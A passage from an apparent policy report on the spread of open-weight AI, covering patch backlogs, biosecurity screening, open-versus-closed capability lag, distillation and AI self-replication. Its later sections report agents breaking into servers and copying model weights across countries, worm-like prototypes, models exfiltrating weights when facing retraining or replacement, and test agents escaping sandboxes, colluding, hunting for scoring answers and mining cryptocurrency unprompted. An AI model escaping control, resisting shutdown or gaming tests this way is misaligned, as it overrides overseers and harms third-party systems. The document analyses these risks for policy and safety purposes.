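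Suppose that a comparable model becomes freely available six months after the private one, which is the lag that CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, assumes. For a single flaw, that is plenty of time. Allow a month to confirm that the flaw is real. Anthropic says a serious one then takes two weeks to patch on average. Aspen Digital reports that organisations take a median of 43 days to fully deal with a flaw on the US government's list of those that attackers are known to exploit. The total is

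30 + 14 + 43 = 87 days,

or about half the interval.

The trouble is the queue. Besides working with partners, Anthropic scans open-source programs, which anyone may use and which small teams, often of volunteers, maintain. Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on software security, recorded Anthropic's tally for 22 May: 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers and 97 patched. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches. Maintainers had therefore fixed 532 flaws in 164 days, or about 97 a month, and 4,458 were still open. At that rate, clearing them would take

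4,458 ÷ 97 ≈ 46 months.

After six months, 87% of those 4,458 flaws would still be open, and after a year, 74% would be. To close them all in six months, maintainers would have to work nearly eight times as fast, even if no new reports arrived, and more than 600 have been arriving each month. Anthropic's models have also flagged nearly 33,000 other candidates that nobody has reported yet.

In this example, defenders find the flaws but fail to fix them. Once the interval is over, an attacker can run a comparable model over the same public code and find many of the same flaws, and needs only one that works. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Aspen Digital cites a tracker in which the average time from disclosure to exploitation is now less than a day, so an organisation that takes 43 days to install a patch is exposed for most of that time.

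The calculation is probably too pessimistic in some respects. Anthropic misses some unannounced fixes, many of the flaws are minor, and maintainers can fix the worst first. Companies repair their own code much faster. Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a model already on general sale. But several maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly, and a longer delay before models spread won't help much unless someone pays for more people or better tools to do the repairs.

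The US government has begun to help with coordination. In July 2026 it announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for reports of software flaws. Aspen Digital found no public explanation of how Gold Eagle would check patches, decide which were urgent or help organisations that can't afford to fix the flaws it reports to them.

### Biological misuse

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Toner thought at the time that the buffer for known pathogens had already begun. Kapoor and Narayanan are less worried. A model can supply information, but an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can intervene at each of these points without restricting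 the model.

The most developed measure is screening by companies that make DNA to order, which check each order against known dangerous sequences. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft published a test of this screening in *Science*. They used open-source AI tools to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins on a computer, and the screening software missed many of the altered versions. After its developers updated it, the software caught on average about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. This is a small success for adaptation, since the defence improved while the design tools stayed public. However, the 97% figure is for detection in a trial, and nobody has measured how much screening reduces the chance of an attack.

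A national screening rule also doesn't bind suppliers abroad, so a buyer whom one company turns away can try another in a country with no such rule. The other biological measures are slow. Software developers can write a patch in two weeks, but scientists have been looking for a universal flu vaccine, one of Toner's examples, for decades. If a model that helps people make a new pathogen spreads within a year or two, stockpiles and monitoring may be ready, but the medicine probably won't be.

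### What nobody can take back

The most serious objection is that published weights can't be withdrawn. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this. They divide resilience measures into those that help however AI turns out, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, and those that might backfire if AI became far more capable than they expect. They put the release of open models in the second group and advise governments to pursue it "cautiously" while staying ready to change course. But a government can change course only on future releases, because it can't recall models people have already downloaded.

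A small team with the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards cheaply, according to research that Bernardi and colleagues cite.

A published model can also become more dangerous after its release. Toner worries that someone will discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. There are signs of this in harnesses, the software that connects models to tools. Aspen Digital reports that Niels Provos reproduced some of Mythos's findings with his own harness and older commercial models, and a start-up, Aisle, claims similar results with open models. A new harness could therefore end a buffer overnight without any new weights, and there would be nobody to regulate.

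With some harms, the attacker has the advantage however well others prepare. A fake sexual image hurts its victim as soon as it circulates, and defenders have nothing to patch beforehand. Courts can punish the person who made it if the police can find him and he lives somewhere that will prosecute.

Supporters disagree about whether this argument covers AI systems that act against their operators' wishes. Narayanan and Kapoor think hardening infrastructure protects against these systems too. Toner explicitly excludes this risk from her argument, because people have long experience adapting to criminals with better tools but have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves.

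### How much risk a release adds

Supporters reply that critics often count all the harm a model could do, when they should count only the harm its release adds. This marginal risk is the expected harm if the developer publishes the model, minus the harm expected anyway from existing models, ordinary software and human experts. Anthropic reasoned the same way in June, when it pointed out that weaker models could also find the flaws that had alarmed the government.

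Closed models can also leak, so some harm is to be expected even if developers don't publish their models. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Nathan Lambert of Interconnects AI notes that outsiders gained access to Mythos during its most restricted trial. He adds that few attackers could afford to run a model of that size, which he guesses would take around 100 Nvidia H100 chips, at about $10,000 a day. Cost is a weaker barrier for models like Mistral Large 4, which needs only eight newer chips. Lambert also allows that the ability to carry out cyberattacks may turn out to be the point beyond which publishing a model is "morally grey".

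Much depends on the starting point for the comparison. Suppose criminals carry out 100 successful attacks a year, and each newly published model raises the number by 4% over the previous one. A regulator might reasonably wave each of them through. After ten releases, the number would be

100 × 1.04¹⁰ ≈ 148.

Attacks would have risen by almost half, even though no single release added much. Supporters could answer that defenders use the same models, so attacks may rise by less than that or even fall. They could also say that if one developer held back, another would publish something similar. The second argument is a good one against asking a single company for restraint, but it is weaker against a rule that binds most of the developers capable of building such a model. The dispute therefore depends on whether governments can delay the spread at all.

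### Countries with no frontier developer

Restrictions mostly burden countries that had no part in building the models. CEPS points out that Glasswing's early access went to companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, and that a head start for defenders helps only if it reaches organisations that couldn't already protect themselves. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the restrictions excessive and likely to harm security in the long run. Anthropic widened access in October 2026 with three tiers that security professionals can apply for, but an American company still decides who qualifies. For a water company in Kenya or a ministry in Peru, an open-weight model may be the only capable model that nobody else can cut off. In his foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls for "responsible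 openness" along with fair access to compute.

Many of the same countries are badly placed to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires passing laws, funding the work and coordinating many agencies, and that even the US government does these things poorly. They think this is one reason restricting a few AI companies by executive order looks so tempting. A government with fewer security specialists will find preparation harder still. A software patch is free to everyone once its maintainer releases it, but each hospital still has to install it.

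Unlike weight security or chip controls, though, a country can begin this work without owning a frontier laboratory or a chip factory. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that it may even be a source of national advantage. A country's net gain from AI is the benefit minus the losses from accidents and attacks, so a country that adopts AI late but copes well with failures could end up ahead of one that adopted it first.

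## How much capability can leave as a file

Each of the four views depends on how much of the best AI systems' capability someone can get from a copy of the weights alone. Guarding weights makes sense if private models are well ahead of published ones. Market regulation needs most customers to keep buying from a company instead of running the model themselves. Chip controls work only if a useful copy needs hardware that few people own. Those who accept that models spread should also hope that published models lag far behind, because Toner's adaptation buffer lasts only as long as that lag.

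### How far published models trail the best

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Epoch rates models on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model then available and measured the lag as the time since the last date on which the world's best model was not clearly better.

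The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. GPT-5 had led with 150 until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. Judged by scores alone, Kimi had caught up with the frontier as it stood on 17 November, 154 days earlier.

Epoch's headline estimate of a four-month lag is generous to open models. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older frontier model if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag rises to six months. The best open model is therefore possibly level with the frontier of four months ago and probably level with that of six months ago.

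Epoch thinks the true gap between open and closed models may be larger still. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models.

DeepSeek's own figures put its V4 Pro model level with American models about two months old. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, tested the model in April 2026 on benchmarks that it had fixed in advance, some of them unpublished. CAISI found the model level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The results were similar for GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai published in June. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model solved 75% of a public set of programming problems, compared with 81% for GPT-5.5. But on a programming test that CAISI had built and kept private, it scored 42%, compared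 with 78% for GPT-5.5.

CAISI combines such results with a method from exam marking. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, and converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out at 800 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month, at 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model completes half the time, the odds for GPT-5.5 would therefore be

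10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14 to 1, or about 93%.

When the frontier is moving fast, a model only a few months behind can be much less capable. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, shows this with an index from the company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on it, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already had 60.

Whether the gap is closing also depends on the test. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on the same index and found that the lag would reach zero around 3 December 2026. When he repeated the exercise for 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The lag had not reached zero, though 93 days is short by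 recent standards. Artificial Analysis has meanwhile rebuilt its index so that developers can't train on most of the test, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

### The lag on cyberattacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open models lag behind closed ones, but only for hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open models 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. To calculate the lag, AISI finds an older closed model with a result similar to the open model's and counts the time between their release dates.

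AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst could manage to others that need a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months before it. The second was a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell short of a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier even when new, so its lag on this test was longer than the headline range.

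AISI warns against applying these figures to other abilities. Every task was about hacking, and developers choose what to train their models for. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old model on hacking but a six-month-old one overall. The gap is harder to establish for biology, which worries governments at least as much. GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biological questions than American models did, but CAISI scored the answers for willingness and detail, not accuracy.

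The 4-to-7-month figure is also a poor guide to the largest recent advance. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and nobody knew how long open models would take to match them. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, shortly before its weights were due to be released. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole break-in in one of ten attempts.

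Kimi K3 earned 32% of the available marks on a test of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. But it never reached the last stage, where the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models reached that stage on 20 of the 41 flaws. The 32% score therefore overstates how useful Kimi K3 would be to an attacker, who needs to reach the last stage.

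That limit may not have held for long. In October, according to the summaries in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. The tests differ, so this doesn't prove that open models have caught up with Mythos Preview. Epoch estimated that month that open models trailed by six to seven months on hacking.

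| Measured by | Open-weight model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best on each day | Many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, some tests private | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking only | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on a long attack |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Several fields, then hacking alone | About 6 months, then about 4 |
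| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking only | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General scores | 93 days |

The measured gap seems to depend more on the choice of tests than on the date. Different evaluators place the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, two, five or eight months behind. For planning, I would use six months as a reasonable middle value and expect a wider gap on long, unfamiliar tasks.

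Open models also cost less to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at the simulated break-in cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Anthropic's models, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which may work as well even though the model is weaker.

### What small machines can run

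Most of those models need a server with several specialised chips. The case for chip controls gets weaker as models with similar abilities start to run on machines people already own.

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) uses results for more than 5,000 open models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard. Puri, a researcher at RAND, averaged each model's scores on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. For each date, he took all the models that had passed a given average and found the size that separated the smallest quarter from the rest. For an average of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year. An equivalent drop would be from 70 billion parameters to about 7 billion, which an ordinary laptop can run.

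The trend is based on fairly modest models. The best model on the leaderboard averaged only 52%, and Hugging Face stopped updating it in early 2025, well before the models that alarmed governments in 2026. Puri also acknowledges that developers may tune models to score well on such tests without making them much more useful.

In August 2025, Epoch AI reported that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as capable as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier, according to a copy of its text on Longterm Wiki. The text adds that the practical lag may be longer because small models are especially likely to be tuned to the tests. The comparison used exam-style questions and general ratings, and a small model that does well on those may still fail partway through a 32-step task.

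Many crimes don't need 32 steps. Puri broke past cases of disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning fraud and fake images into the posts, emails, pictures and recordings a criminal would have to produce, and measured how much computing each item took with models below 30 billion parameters. Ten Nvidia V100s, older chips that are sold second-hand and that the United States doesn't restrict, would cover every campaign he studied. Everyday commercial work, such as filtering spam or training a system to recommend products, took more computing than any of the campaigns, so a tightening chip limit would stop that work before it stopped the criminals.

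Puri admits that nobody has fully proved that models this small are good enough for the job, but he cites suggestive evidence. In one experiment, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In another, listeners recognised synthetic speech from very small models only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The dangerous capabilities for fraud and propaganda have probably already left in files that nobody can recall. The capabilities needed to break into well-defended networks have only partly left, so guarding weights or chips can still make a difference there.

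### What downloads show

Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to March 2026, according to a report by the company. That makes China a leading source of the model files in circulation, but download share is a poor guide to how much people use the models.

Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files. A test program that fetches the same model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a cloud company that fetches it once may serve a million customers. Hugging Face doesn't count copies that people pass on elsewhere. Small models also tend to get more downloads because more people have a machine that can run them, so a country that publishes many small models will look more important than one that publishes a single large one.

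A model can also be famous without being used for much work. DeepSeek's R1 caused a sensation in January 2025, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". That is surely an exaggeration. They contrast R1 with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which they consider capable of much of the programming work that customers pay Anthropic for.

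The 41% describes where the developers are based, so a government can't use it to tell which countries the copies went to or whether anyone there is running them.

### Leaks, thefts and distillation

The best-known leaks of unpublished weights came from people the developer had trusted. In March 2023, somebody posted Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, a compressed copy of a Mistral model appeared on Hugging Face, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. These cases support the American idea of attaching security conditions to licensed copies, since each new holder is another possible source of a leak.

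No leading developer appears to have confirmed that hackers or a foreign state stole the weights of its best model. This is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a spy would want to keep one secret. The outsiders who gained access to Mythos during its restricted trial could use the model, which is a less serious breach than stealing its weights.

Accusations of distillation are far more specific. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee on China that people at DeepSeek had got round its access restrictions, partly by disguising where their requests came from. Later that month Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of those to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

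DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but that the underlying model had trained on web pages, which may contain text from other AI systems. Outsiders can't easily check either side's claims because the evidence is in the companies' own logs and training data.

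Even at the scale Anthropic alleges, distillation cannot have supplied most of what these models learned. Suppose an average exchange ran to 2,000 tokens. The total would be

16 million × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens,

while a large model first trains on ten trillion tokens or more. The copied answers would be about 0.3% of that. A company that distils still needs its own chips, engineers and half-finished model. What it saves is some of the expensive work at the end, when a developer teaches a model to reason through problems and use tools, and good examples are scarce.

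Distillation also passes on only what the questioner asks about and the other model answers. Developers of closed models block many requests that look like hacking, so a model trained on their models' answers gets few examples of a finished attack. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was weak on the hardest hacking tasks. The weakness is consistent with that explanation, but Moonshot may instead have put less effort into that kind of training.

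It matters a lot for policy how much of the short lag is due to distillation. If distillation explains two or three of the months that open developers have gained, closed developers could regain those months by checking their customers more carefully, without the need for an export licence. If it explains very little, blocking accounts would annoy honest customers without lengthening the lag.

### What stays with the developer

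A published model file carries nearly all of the model's tested ability. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, ran it on its own cloud servers at 8-bit precision and reproduced Z.ai's results on two public tests. It needed little help from Z.ai, which is based in Beijing. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a short instruction that Z.ai had supplied, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

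Computing power does not travel with the file, and tests support Ansari's point that more of it lets the same weights do more. A Lyptus Research study, reported by The Decoder, measured the difficulty of hacking tasks by how long they take a human. GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of about 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens, and tasks of 10.5 hours when the limit was raised to ten million.

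Someone with a single server can also run a model for longer, but can't make many attempts at once. Suppose a server processes 2,000 tokens a second. An attempt at AISI's simulated break-in that used the full limit of 100 million tokens would take about 14 hours. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts, as Kimi K3 did, would take nearly six days on average to succeed. A company with a thousand such servers could expect about 100 successes in the first 14 hours. So although chip controls can't stop a patient attacker who has one target, they can prevent attacks on thousands of targets at once.

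A copied file doesn't improve on its own. The developer's staff keep building better models and fixing weaknesses in the old one, but a thief gets none of that work. If published models catch up in about six months, a stolen model stays ahead for about that long, and then the thief could get an equally good one for free. A foreign state with its own laboratories could gain more, such as by using the stolen model to help train its next one.

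The published estimates also don't capture everything that closed developers have. Most measure the lag behind a model that the public or outside testers could use. If a developer keeps a better model in-house, the lag behind that model is longer, and outsiders cannot measure it.

### Measurements that would settle it

Nearly all of this evidence compares one company's model with another's. Measuring how portable a frontier system is would require moving one. A developer could lend the weights of its best closed model to a government institute, which would run them on a single server with publicly available software. The institute would then compare the results with those from the developer's own service, using private tasks and the same number of tokens. Any shortfall would show how much of the model's ability depends on the developer's software and staff. Repeating the test with compressed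 versions would show the smallest machine on which the model can still complete long tasks.

An experiment could also measure distillation directly. Researchers would train two copies of the same unfinished model, one with several million answers from a closed model, and test both on tasks the closed model had refused and tasks it had answered.

Figures on use would have to come from the companies that host models, which know how many tokens each model processes and which countries the customers are in. These figures would leave out models run on private servers, so governments would still be guessing about the users who worry them most. The lag needs to be measured separately in each field, using private tests, starting with biology, where governments have no good estimate of how long they have to prepare.

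## Can a model spread across borders by itself, and could it be stopped

In nearly every case so far, a person moved the model. Either a developer published it, a customer leaked it, or a rival trained on its answers. If an AI agent could move a model without anyone's help, a government would have no exporter to license or seller to fine.

An agent might be able to copy a model but never try, or it might try repeatedly and fail. Even if a copy starts running abroad, the machine's owner may delete it, or it may shut down because nobody pays for the server. Researchers have mostly tested whether agents can copy a model, which is the easiest part to test. They know much less about what agents would do unprompted, and very little about how long a copy would survive.

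### From supplied access to a break-in

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) connected 32 models to the same harness and told each to make a working copy of itself on another device. Each model had ten attempts. A copy counted only if it ran separately from the original and answered requests. Eleven of the 32 succeeded, including one small enough for a personal computer. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion.

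The researchers, at Fudan University in Shanghai, had given the agents access to the target, so no agent had to break in. For safety, they ran the test in isolated software environments on a physical server. They chose mainly open-weight models because if an agent depends on a model that OpenAI hosts, a copy of the agent stops working when OpenAI switches off its server.

Black, Stickland and colleagues scored the skills needed for copying separately, instead of asking for a complete copy, in RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that the AI Security Institute published in 2025. The tasks cover four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of the weights, installing them on new machines and staying there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each. According to the AI Security Institute, models were good at obtaining computing power, for example by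 navigating a cloud provider's website, but struggled to set up copies and keep access to the machines. The researchers concluded that models did not yet pose a credible threat but were improving quickly.

The institute warned that an agent could pass every component task and still fail to replicate. Errors accumulate over a long job. An agent that completes each of ten steps 90% of the time will finish all ten in only

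0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

of its attempts.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI abilities, tested the whole process of self-replication. An agent had to find a flaw in a target server, break in, install a model and its harness, and check that the copy worked. The table gives results for some of the models on the main target. The success rates leave out runs in which the model refused.

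| Model | Weights it copied | Working copies | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 77 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 2 of 36 (6%) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 4 |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 of 47 (0%) | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 46 |

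The Claude and GPT agents copied another model's weights because their own stay on their developers' servers. Opus 4.6 is very good at installing another model, so its 81% result doesn't show whether it could get its own weights out of Anthropic. The models' refusals offer little protection. GPT-5.4 refused more often than it complied, but the Qwen models' refusals were inconsistent and depended on how the researchers described the task.

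Opus 4, released in May 2025, broke into the target in all 36 runs but moved the weights across in only eight. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 moved them in 35 of 36. Almost all of the improvement was in installation, which is ordinary technical work that developers want their models to do well. They would find it hard to train that skill out of a model without making it less useful.

### Four countries in under three hours

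In another Palisade test, an agent using Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, started on a rented server in Canada with a single instruction. It broke into a server in the United States, installed its own weights and harness, and gave the new copy the same instruction. The American copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the Finnish copy to one in India. Nobody intervened until the researchers stopped the experiment. The three moves took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, far less time than any of the four governments would need to react.

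Air and colleagues report this as one completed chain, without a success rate, so it shows that a model can complete such a chain but not that it usually would. If each move succeeded as often as in the main test, about one time in three, all three would succeed about 4% of the time (⅓ × ⅓ × ⅓).

The test conditions also favoured the agent. The researchers built the targets themselves, gave each one an easy flaw, and left out the defences a company would normally have. They put login details in places where real applications rarely keep them, and they told the agent which machine to attack. Each target also had a specialised chip with enough memory for the model. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside a laboratory would probably be finding servers that have such chips and are both reachable and poorly defended.

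If every copy made another each hour, there would be 2²⁴ of them, nearly 17 million, after a day. The agents would run out of machines that can run the model long before that, so the number of such machines limits the spread. That number grows as models get smaller.

A team led from the University of Toronto built something closer to a conventional computer worm, meaning malware that copies itself from machine to machine. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues released their prototype on a test network of Linux and Windows computers and smaller internet-connected devices. It ran open-weight models on the machines it had captured. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, gives its success rates as about 80% for finding flaws, 53% for exploiting them and 88% for copying itself, the last with ready-made tools. Together these come to

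0.80 × 0.53 × 0.88 ≈ 37%.

An ordinary worm relies on flaws that its author chose in advance, so it stops spreading once people repair them. The prototype worked out an attack for each machine it met, so no single repair would have stopped it.

### Cheap devices

In October 2026, Anthropic asked whether a model could spread without specialised servers. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimate that small models may be months away from copying themselves between household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. Their evidence comes from separate experiments, each covering part of the process.

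In one, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get a model running on unfamiliar hardware, and it managed this on eight of nine types. In another, the researchers ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* gives its speed as 0.39 tokens a second. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take

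500 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 1,280 seconds, or 21 minutes.

A third experiment tested spreading across eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, the large Chinese model that the Hugging Face investigators used in July, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and ran on a separate server throughout. It installed Llama 3.1 8B on the devices, a far smaller model that could not have carried out the spread itself. The researchers had also left the devices open, with no password. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes the researchers' statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" and notes that they treat the results as an upper bound.

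Models capable enough to spread are still too big for the devices, and those that fit make too many mistakes. Zhou and Freeman expect models of up to 30 billion parameters to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they improve at their past rate. Tom's Hardware reports that they based this on general scores from Epoch's index. Those scores are a weak basis for forecasting small models, because developers often tune such models to the tests. But copies can learn from each other. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that when each copy of the 9-billion-parameter model read notes left by earlier ones, its success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation.

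Even a working replicator of this kind would be slow. Anthropic estimates that the 9-billion-parameter model would need 28 to 51 hours to set itself up at the speed of the television boxes, whereas ordinary malware takes seconds. Kimwolf, a criminal network of infected devices, captured more than two million of them at its peak. Anthropic estimates that a network of that size would provide about as much computing power as 40 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 5% of the threshold for requiring a licence under the American remote-access rule.

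Cheap devices would help a rogue agent survive more than they would help it become powerful. They matter for policy mainly because controls on specialised chips don't cover them.

Outside specialists disagree about how much of this is new. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied worms since the early 2000s, says in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that calling it self-replication is "somewhat of a misnomer". He expects a real version to put a small program on most devices and take its instructions from a model elsewhere. He thinks AI would mainly make it cheaper to adapt malware to new devices, which people now do by hand. Chris Canal, whose company tests AI models, thinks the threat is real but would have expected it in the summer of 2027. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration"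 in the paper, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois cautioned in AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) that nobody had independently verified Anthropic's work.

### Whether agents would try

In all these experiments, people told the agents to spread. The evidence on whether an agent would do so on its own comes from situations that researchers designed to provoke the behaviour.

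Pan and colleagues report cases in which an agent working on an unrelated task found signs that people meant to shut it down and copied itself before they could. Air and colleagues collect several other results. In one study, more than half the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of machines. In another, models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after reading that a newer model would replace them. Claude 3 Opus tried to take its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% without that training.

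The contrast between those last figures suggests that the inclination depends heavily on circumstances. According to Air and colleagues, the AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts at replication in its tests, even though success on its replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. This is reassuring about the models it tested, but developers are training agents to pursue goals over longer periods, and an agent has a practical reason to avoid being shut down before it finishes a long task.

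A criminal could tell an open-weight model to spread and then lose control of it, so a model could go rogue without being inclined to spread on its own. Evidence on ability therefore matters more for open-weight models, while evidence on inclination matters more for models that developers keep private.

### What happened in 2026

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were apparently looking for the answers to the test they had escaped from. METR, an American organisation that measures what AI agents can do, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. It also found that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

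The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It then moved to contain them.

The breach led Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that, unlike OpenAI's agents, the Claude models did not need to exploit an unknown flaw to get online. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner. The models treated real companies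 as part of the exercise, which looks more like a mistake than an escape.

No published account of these incidents describes a model copying its own weights. In the closest case, reported by Anadolu Agency in July, a malicious software package from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, but the model itself stayed where it was. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* recounts an earlier case in which an experimental agent built by scientists linked to Alibaba got out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without instruction or permission. The agent obtained computing power to do this but did not copy itself.

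Agents have escaped from tests, entered other people's computers and taken resources, though no single incident involved all three and the agents were not trying to replicate. The incidents undermine the assumption that a well-equipped developer would notice at once if its agents misbehaved. OpenAI took a week to notice, even though the agents were its own and it had its own records of what they did.

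### Paying for computers and staying hidden

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) describes how such abilities might combine. A model gets beyond its developer's control through theft, publication or its own escape. Agents running the model then earn or steal money, use it to get more computing power, and start more copies. They spread across many hidden sites so that the authorities can't shut them all down in one raid. A large enough population could then do serious damage. METR saw no decisive barrier to growth on this scale. It suggested, for example, that agents with a 5% share of email fraud against businesses could make hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

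Developers, however, have loosened their own rules on autonomous replication. Anthropic's safety policy at first listed it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but Air and colleagues report that the company had removed it from the list by 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release.

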